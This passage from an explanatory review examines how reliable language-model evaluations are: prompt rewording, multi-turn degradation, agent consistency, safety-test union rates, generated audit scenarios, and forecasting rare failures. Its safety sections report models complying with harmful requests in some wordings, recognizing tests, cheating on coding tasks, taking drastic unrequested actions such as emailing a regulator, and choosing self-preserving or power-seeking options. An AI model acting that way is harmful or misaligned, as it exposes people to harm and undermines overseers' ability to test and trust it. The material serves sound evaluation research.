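GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes and scored 0.74 (17 shared genes out of 23 distinct genes across both lists). Gemini 3 kept only 3 genes and scored 0.08. Claude kept all of its genes and scored 1.00.

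The two prompts gave different instructions. The first asked the models to use both the effect size (how much a gene's activity differed between the samples) and the statistical evidence. The second told them to rank mainly by effect size and to use the statistical evidence only for ties. A model that followed the second prompt should probably have changed its list, so these results don't show that Claude did best. Gemini may have changed its list because it followed the new instruction. On a nearly identical version of the first prompt, Gemini's list exactly matched a ranking by statistical evidence, while Claude's had no genes in common with that ranking. On another prompt, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

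Repeatability and robustness are therefore separate properties, and a model can have both and still be wrong. Ten identical runs on one prompt give no information about how the model will respond to another prompt, whether a paraphrase or, as here, a slightly different request. The experiment used only one data set, so its three scores are a poor basis for ranking the models.

### Instructions spread over several turns

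Benchmarks usually give a model the whole task at once, but people often add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of this by splitting benchmark questions across several messages. One question asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time. The right answer is 5 hours, but a model that answers before the melting comes up will say 3.

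The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering six tasks, such as writing code, querying databases and solving mathematics problems. They ran each setup ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-4.1 dropped from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The models often had several attempts, because a conversation continued until they gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

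Splitting a question into pieces also rewords it, so Laban and colleagues tried presenting all the pieces together as a list. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the drop. The researchers also tested whether repeating the information would help two of the models. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
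|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One new piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One new piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Although the final message restated everything GPT-4o needed, the model scored 14 points lower than when that list was the whole conversation, so the earlier turns must have lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then stick to their first attempt after new facts arrive.

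They also tried to separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. For each instruction, they took the scores from ten runs and defined

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10},$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Spreading the instructions over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose consistency.

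Part of this result comes from how aptitude and unreliability are defined. In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right and scores 100 or wrong and scores 0. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 of 10 runs when it gets all the facts at once, and in 5 of 10 when it gets them one by one. Its best runs still score 100 but its worst now score 0, so aptitude stays the same and unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Even with 2 successes in 10, aptitude would be 100. The models can evidently still do the tasks some of the time, but a user who has one conversation is less likely to get the right answer.

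Setting the temperature to 0 lowered GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the model got the full instruction at once. But in conversations of several turns, unreliability stayed around 30, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Small differences in the arithmetic can change a word in the first reply, and every later turn builds on that changed reply.

The simulated user was unrealistic, since few people reveal exactly one fact per message. But a similar effect appeared in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, where the instruction came in only two pieces. Real conversations may also be harder than the simulated ones, because some users never supply all the information.

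Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misunderstand what the user wants but haven't lost any ability. The models' good scores when they get all the pieces in one message support the claim that no ability is lost. So do the results in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), where models with 3 to 14 billion parameters learned from their own single-turn behavior and recovered 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. But working out what a user wants from an incomplete request is also an ability, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as one. Chen and colleagues write that even frontier models still have a gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance.

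The medical test by Yun and colleagues also included conversations in which the user mentioned a friend's experience, asked for reassurance and then announced a decision. Switching between positive and negative framing reduced agreement between the model's answers by 7.7 points in these conversations, compared with 3.0 points for single questions. However, each turn put more pressure on the model to agree with the user, so we can't tell how much of the larger drop came from the length of the conversation.

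### Agents that work in many steps

An agent's task can involve dozens of steps, and each one adds text to the prompt for the next. An agent can also do things that are hard to undo, such as canceling a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependable agents are, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

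Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. From GAIA, they took the 165 validation questions, which require web browsing, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent is an airline's customer service representative, with a simulated customer and a database of bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 verified ones. The agents did each task five times with the original instructions. They also worked from five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data.

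Their 12 measures fall into four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If $p$ is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, then

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average of } (2p - 1)^2 \text{ over all tasks}.$$

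A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ if it succeeds in four of five runs, and only 0.04 if it succeeds in three of five. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs on five tasks. One always succeeds on three tasks and always fails on the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three of five runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. The first agent is easier to use safely because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

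Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the original instructions:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on originals}},\ 1\right).$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the score is capped at 1. Like other comparisons of average accuracy, the score does not show gains and losses that cancel out.

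Most models handled tool failures well, scoring close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. They differed far more when prompts were paraphrased. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but the accuracy of several models dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a small misreading of a GAIA question can start a different web search.

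The paper calls it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than rewording, but the fault test may have been too mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retried a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults, so only about 2% of all calls (20% × 10.5%) would have returned an error to the agent.

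The paraphrases weren't all equivalent either. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase of it mentions both France and Paris, so the model no longer has to work out the country or its capital. Rabanser and colleagues don't describe a check like the one Faghih and colleagues used to confirm that meaning was preserved, so some of the differences between models may come from faulty paraphrases.

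Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

They also combined consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score and tracked it over 24 months of model releases. Accuracy rose steadily, but reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On average, the models' confidence came closer to their actual accuracy, but on GAIA it became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They scored safety separately because an average could hide a rare but severe failure. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most common violation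 was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The formula for consistency may explain part of the slow progress. Over many runs, an agent with a 10% chance of success on each task has a consistency of 0.64, because it nearly always fails. If a better model raises its success rate to 60%, its consistency falls to 0.04. Consistency rises with accuracy only once an agent succeeds more often than it fails, which may also be one reason small models looked so consistent. Still, a good average success rate doesn't mean an agent will succeed every time it attempts the same task.

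Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and because τ-bench had only 26 tasks, each one accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and runs it step by step, and another scaffold might have given different results. They set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the higher settings some products use. They couldn't do this for the reasoning models, which ran at their default settings, so those models weren't tested under quite the same conditions as the others.

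## Safety tests under rephrased, generated and adversarial scenarios

In a capability test, a right answer in one wording can make up for a wrong answer in another, because most readers want to know the average. In a safety test, if a model refuses to help with a poisoning in four wordings but helps in the fifth, the four refusals don't undo the harm, and a poisoner can keep rewording the request. Testers therefore need to know how many harmful requests would succeed in at least one wording, as well as the average, which is useful for estimating how often ordinary use leads to harm.

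The *union rate* measures this. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when a model fails on request $i$ in wording $j$ and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ requests

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\, y_{ij}.$$

Suppose a tester tries ten harmful requests, each in three wordings. The model helps with request 1 in the standard wording, with requests 1 and 4 in Chinese, and with request 7 in a paraphrase. The failure rates are 10%, 20% and 10%, so the average is 13% and the highest rate for any one wording is 20%. The union rate is 30%, because the model helped with three of the ten requests in at least one wording.

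The union rate can't be lower than the rate for the worst wording, and extra wordings can raise it but never lower it. Run-to-run variation raises it too. A model that failed at random in 5% of runs would fail at least once on 23% of requests over five runs, even if the wording never changed. A union rate should therefore be compared with results from repeated runs of one wording.

### One harmful request in five forms

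Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violent crime. They prepared each request in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase by back-translation, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received the same text at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply contained useful harmful content, and its verdicts agreed well with a human annotator's on 185 replies ($\kappa$ = 0.86).

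The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model helped with. The last column comes from a separate set of 250 harmless requests.

| Model | Original form | Worst single form | Any of the five forms (union rate) | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form | Harmless requests answered in the original, refused in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
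| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's failure rate from 7.6% to 13.5% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original showed a statistically clear difference, and five of those were improvements, though the test could easily have missed moderate effects. Even so, the union rate (the share of requests that failed in at least one form) exceeded the rate for the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points, because different requests failed in different forms.

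Average failure rates can be misleading here, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show. The share of requests it helped with in at least one of the five forms was nearly twice the share it helped with in the original form. But none of the four rewordings raised its failure rate, and its average over all five forms was about 10%, compared with 14.9% for the original. A tester who looked only at averages would therefore conclude that rewording made the model safer.

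To check for run-to-run variation, Zhou and colleagues sent the original form of each request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording, but the judge's safety verdict never changed for either model. The repeats produced no new failures in 370 requests, compared with 9.2% and 6.2% when the form changed. This is good evidence that the form caused the new failures in these two models. But the check didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect (13.0%), so part of that effect could be run-to-run variation.

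A reworded request may also ask for something slightly different. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the translated forms kept the harmful intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Counting only the forms that kept the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate from 27.8% to 25.9% and left the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 unchanged. However, the same model judged both intent and harm, so its mistakes could affect both judgments.

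On average, testing one form found 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and testing three found 85%. Zhou and colleagues suggest a budget of about three forms. But these percentages describe only this set of forms. Three of the four rewordings came from the same translation tools, so they may fail on the same requests more often than unrelated wordings would. A sixth form could reveal more requests that fail, which would lower all the percentages. The five models are also several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

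A developer could lower the union rate by making the model refuse more often, but that would be a poor solution because models already refuse some harmless requests. The harmless requests in this test came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that models are prone to refuse. Between 6% and 18% of them were answered in their original form but refused in another. Some of these refusals may be run-to-run variation, since the noise check covered only harmful requests. The harmful and harmless requests also covered different topics, so it is hard to tell whether harmful answers or unnecessary refusals are more common. But the results suggest that testing a single wording can miss both.

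### Rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Safety tests also cover tendencies such as lying, trying to persuade people of harmful ideas, and telling users what they want to hear (*sycophancy*). In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training program spent five days testing whether rewording changes the results of such tests. They gave 14 models 26 altered versions of each prompt, with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone and framing, and repeated each version four times. They repeated each original prompt 20 times to measure how much results varied between runs.

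The results were mostly inconsistent. More capable models weren't reliably steadier, and changes of tone didn't reliably have larger effects than typos. In the sycophancy test, almost all the models changed more when the prompt was reworded than when it stayed the same, but the direction varied. Only hypothetical framing had a consistent effect, making models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, mainly because of a few Llama models. A hypothetical question is also arguably a different request, so this effect may not be sensitivity to surface form.

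The design was too small to show much more than this. It used two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. With four repeats of each prompt and variation, a yes-or-no measure such as honesty can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If a model lies half the time, that estimate has a standard error of 25 percentage points. The three tests and 26 variations also made 78 comparisons, so about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

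More repeats would have made the estimates for those few prompts more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether the same rewording affects other prompts in the same way. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't. The lack of a clear pattern is therefore only weak evidence that rewording has no systematic effect on these tendencies, and the sycophancy results are a reason to run a larger test.

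### Repeating the same prompt

A model can also fail occasionally on a request whose wording stays the same. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. The first test imitated ordinary practice by running each prompt three times at temperature 0. The second used 100 runs at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

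In the three-run test, 81.7% of model-prompt combinations had no failures. More runs revealed occasional failures in many prompts that had looked safe, and the estimates stabilized only after about 20 to 50 runs. Some models with similar scores in the short test differed by up to a factor of two in the long one.

If a model fails on a prompt in 5% of runs, three runs will all be safe 86% of the time, while 100 runs will almost certainly include a failure. But Broadwater also concludes that short tests systematically underestimate the probability of failure, which doesn't follow if the runs are independent. Three runs of a prompt with a 5% failure rate will usually give a measured rate of 0% and occasionally 33%, and over many such prompts these results average out to 5%. Short tests do underestimate the number of prompts that *sometimes* fail, and they estimate the failure rate for any single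 prompt very imprecisely.

In a preliminary test with one small model, Gemma 3n, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the failure rate only modestly, from 5.5% to 7.6%. The failure rate also counts prompts that fail every time, so the 5.5% doesn't show that the model was unpredictable at temperature 0. Broadwater reports that models switched between refusing and complying on some prompts at a fixed setting, but doesn't say how many prompts.

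Zhou and colleagues saw no such switching at temperature 0, but they repeated each request only five times. They also counted only useful harmful content as a failure, while Broadwater counted incoherent replies as well. Two of Broadwater's four models were small enough to run on a laptop and may have been less consistent.

### Scenarios written by another model

A list of fixed requests can't cover situations that develop over many steps, such as an agent discovering fraud in a company's files. Writing such scenarios by hand is slow, so developers now use language models to write them and act them out.

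In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing models in generated scenarios. A tester writes a seed, which is a short instruction describing the situation. An auditor model then writes the system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviors such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose Inspect Petri comes with over 170 seeds.

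Petri's scores depend heavily on the choice of seeds. The same model will have a lower average deception score if 20 of 181 seeds give it a reason to deceive someone than if 60 do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models. A deception score of 0.1 doesn't mean that the model deceives 10% of its users.

Petri looks for many kinds of bad behavior, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often one chosen behavior appears. Bloom works in four stages. A model first expands the tester's description of the behavior, then writes scenarios that might bring it out. Another model acts out each scenario with the model being tested, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Testers can control how varied the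 scenarios are. At a diversity setting of 0.2, for example, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios plus four variants of each.

Gupta and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86. They also instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users, and checked whether Bloom could distinguish these models from ordinary ones. It could for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often.

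Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. The scores varied little between runs for scenarios that nearly always or almost never brought out the behavior, and most for those in between. Scores across variants of the same scenario showed the same pattern. But they didn't subtract the variation between identical runs, so we can't tell how much of the variation across variants came from the changes to the scenario.

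The settings of the evaluating model can affect the results as much as the scenarios do. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how often they favored themselves when asked to judge neutrally. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's $W$, was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setup, but the order of the other three models was much less certain. Longer conversations didn't always reveal more bias, because the model had time to take back a biased first answer.

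Bloom is poorly suited to measuring sensitivity to wording because it can't guarantee that two scenarios differ by exactly one word. They can also differ in their facts, their pressures and the simulated user's behavior. However, a high elicitation rate across many scenarios makes it less likely that a finding depends on one particular phrasing.

### How realistic the scenarios are

Generated scenarios are a good guide to real use only if they resemble it, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge model a Petri transcript next to a real one and asked which was real. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the Petri transcript, so 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

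In five coding scenarios, the win rate was 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised it to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5, the model being tested, cheated on the coding tasks about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring about the older results. When Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment with the older Sonnet 3.7, it cheated slightly more often in the more realistic scenarios, but the margin of error was wide. Both comparisons covered only one kind of misbehavior, and the scenarios were still easy to tell from real use in most cases.

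The same materials helped little with a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. Its win rate started near zero and reached only 19.3% even after Kissane and colleagues rewrote the scenario and added real materials. Such a situation looks like a test because it is so unusual. The judge also tended to mistake harmful requests from real users for tests, so a low win rate doesn't always mean that the auditor did a poor job.

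In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried a more general method on newer models. The auditor drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticizes the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the most realistic one. The table shows the win rates over about 149 seeds.

| Model tested | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
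|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These are large relative gains, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the real transcript more than nine times out of ten. They were choosing between two transcripts side by side, which is easier than recognizing a test while taking it, so the win rates probably exaggerate how often a model would recognize one.

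The added realism also changed what the scenarios tested. They became longer and less blunt, and matched the tester's instructions less closely. The judge's score for concerning behavior rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in ordinary Petri had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios rarely created the conditions that led to it. Anthropic had a related problem with Petri 2.0, where some models missed opportunities for misbehavior when those opportunities were less obvious. A lower score on more realistic scenarios can therefore mean that the old result was artificial or that the new test no longer elicits the behavior.

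Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of compute to let the auditor try more approaches, giving it 235 turns instead of 30. The worst conversation from each of these longer audits was more concerning than those produced by criticism and revision, but less realistic. A tester with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between finding more failures and finding ones that are likely to occur in use.

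### Searching for the worst case

In adversarial testing, a tester or a program changes the prompt in response to the model's answers until the model fails or the budget runs out. The result depends on the effort spent as well as on the model. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. A report that a model "resisted 90% of attacks" therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts.

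Real attempts are rarely independent. A hundred near-copies of a failed prompt may reveal almost nothing new, while a search that adapts to each answer can improve quickly. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers choose several attempt budgets in advance and report the results at each one, along with the stopping rule and the judge's criteria. Otherwise, testers can stop at whichever point supports the conclusion they want.

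A successful adversarial search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how common it is, because the tester deliberately moved away from ordinary prompts. The failure may be so rare that no user will ever encounter it. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, since the tester may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon. The worst case is highly relevant to misuse, because someone trying to misuse a model will search for failures too, but prevalence is a better guide to harm that users run into by accident.

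### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model used by millions of people can fail regularly in ways that no test of ordinary size will reveal. If a failure has probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent conversations is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including it. A tester would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In 10 million real conversations, the same failure would occur about 100 times.

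If the test with 10,000 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, so the result is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Even this limit assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones and that the judge misses no failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behavior. This gives more information than recording only whether the model failed, since two prompts that both look safe might have probabilities of one in a billion and one in 10,000. The highest probabilities in a small test can then indicate how high they will go in a larger set of prompts.

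Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. It implies that, for many distributions,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

when $n$ is large. They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

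For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts became ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, it will be about 2.67 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top prompt in 100,000. So even though the riskiest prompt in the test almost never caused a failure, the riskiest in 100,000 would be expected to cause one about once in 60 tries.

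The total risk also includes the many prompts with low probabilities. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$ and each prompt gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 10,000 prompts that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance, this comes to 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then made forecasts from a small sample and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, with as few as 100 test prompts, 72% of forecasts were within that range.

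A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, though it may be enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

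Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more answers to each prompt and checked them for a key term. These forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude (about a factor of 1.5), but sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether system prompts written for ordinary jobs would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the test used only multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does as an agent.

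The forecast depends on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the prompts in use. That was true in the experiments, because the same model wrote both sets. Real users find new uses for a model, and people who want to misuse it change their approach when it refuses. The ten highest values may also not reflect a rare kind of prompt that behaves differently from the rest, such as one in a language the test didn't include. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past user requests, which would make the prompts more realistic but wouldn't cover uses that nobody has tried yet.

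## Ways to make outputs less sensitive to wording

A developer can reduce prompt sensitivity by controlling the prompt, correcting or combining the model's answers, or training the model further. Several such methods raise average accuracy but leave the accuracy gap between wordings about as wide as before.

### Controlling the prompt

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes most of the prompt itself, so it can keep the layout constant by putting every request into one fixed template. This doesn't make the model more robust, and the users' own words still vary. The company may also have picked a bad template by chance, so it should compare several on its own task, and do so again whenever it changes models, since good templates rarely carry over.

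Explicit instructions also help, probably because they leave less ambiguity about the kind of answer wanted. With structured output, software enforces a fixed form for the reply, such as one letter from a list. This ensures that the next program can read the reply, but rewording the question can still change which letter the model picks.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) found that accuracy varied less across prompt formats when software ranked the permitted answers by probability than when the model wrote its answer freely. This held for all eight models compared. With ranking, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats fell from about 16 points to 1.5 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and from 5.5 to 3 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

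Hua and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their LLM judge accepted any answer with the right meaning. Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match, so some of the instability they measured may come from correct answers in an unexpected form. Those answers would still fail in a product that needs an exact form. For long mathematical solutions, which have no list of answers to rank, Seleznyov and colleagues found that which way of picking tokens was steadier depended on the model.

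### Calibrating the answer probabilities

A prompt can tilt a model toward one answer whatever the question, as when GPT-3 kept repeating the last label it had seen. Calibration estimates this tilt and removes it. Zhao and colleagues did so by replacing the question with an empty placeholder such as "N/A" and checking which answers the model still favored. A later method, Batch Calibration, uses a batch of $B$ real questions instead. It scores each possible answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

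$$\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(y \mid x_i),$$

and picks the answer with the highest score.

Suppose a model reads four film reviews, and its log probability for "positive" exceeds its log probability for "negative" by 2.4, 1.6, 0.5 and 0.3. It labels all four positive. Subtracting the average gap of 1.2 leaves 1.2, 0.4, −0.7 and −0.9, so the last two labels become negative. If another prompt format adds 1 to every gap, the average also rises by 1, so the labels stay the same after subtraction. This method can't correct for an edit that changes the gap for only one review, and it mislabels two reviews in this example if all four are actually positive.

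### Combining several wordings by vote

Another option is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If each of five answers has an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.837,$$

or about 84%. The vote costs five times as much as one answer.

Answers from the same model are rarely independent. Suppose a model gets 49% of questions right in every wording and 21% wrong in every wording, and has a 70% chance of answering each of the remaining 30% correctly in any given wording. Its average accuracy is 70%, but a majority vote over five wordings raises that to only 49 + 30 × 0.837 = 74%. On a question that the model gets right in only 30% of wordings, the vote lowers the chance of a right answer to 16%. Voting therefore makes answers more consistent even where it makes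 them less accurate. Asking the same wording five times reduces run-to-run variation but not the effect of that wording.

Another option is to average the probabilities from the different wordings, but a single bad template can then change the answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and four templates give the right one a probability of 0.55 while the fifth gives it 0.02. The average is 0.44, so averaging picks the wrong answer. A majority vote would pick the right one, four to one.

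### Four methods on the same tasks

Seleznyov and colleagues compared these methods on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and varied capitalization, separators, spacing and answer-option labels. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples. For each task, they measured the spread in accuracy over ten formats, then tested whether each method changed the average spread.

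Batch Calibration did best, raising average accuracy for all eight models and clearly narrowing the spread for six. Template Ensembles, which average the probabilities from five formats, narrowed the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one format sometimes did badly. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding replaces random tokens in the prompt and penalizes answers whose probabilities change a lot. It ranked last on average when Seleznyov and colleagues scored how well each method separated the classes.

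The fourth method was further training on examples in varied formats, using LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. This raised accuracy far more than the other methods did, as expected, since it was the only one that learned from correct answers. But it narrowed the spread for only one model, widened it for another and made no clear difference for six.

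The researchers then altered the tasks so that one class made up 90% of the examples. Batch Calibration's average rank among the five approaches (including the baseline) fell from 2.6 to 3.2, the largest drop. As in the film review example, the error arises because the method assumes that the answers are fairly evenly distributed. A developer who knows the real proportions could correct for them.

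LoRA's accuracy and variation hardly changed when models trained on some combinations of format elements were tested on new combinations of the same elements, perhaps because training had added little robustness in the first place. Training on a different data set did much more harm and left accuracy below the baseline, so most of LoRA's original gain came from learning the tasks.

They also tested two larger models on ten of the tasks, using a vote because developers often can't see such models' full probabilities.

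| Model and method | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary prompt | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary prompt | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4.1, vote | 62.5% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3, ordinary prompt | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3, vote | 74.2% | 2.8 points |

The larger models were much steadier, although the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting narrowed the spread in 19 of 20 cases and barely changed accuracy, as we'd expect if most errors are shared between formats. Both models are now more than a year old. The study covers only format changes, so it doesn't show how well voting works for paraphrases.

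### Training on varied wordings

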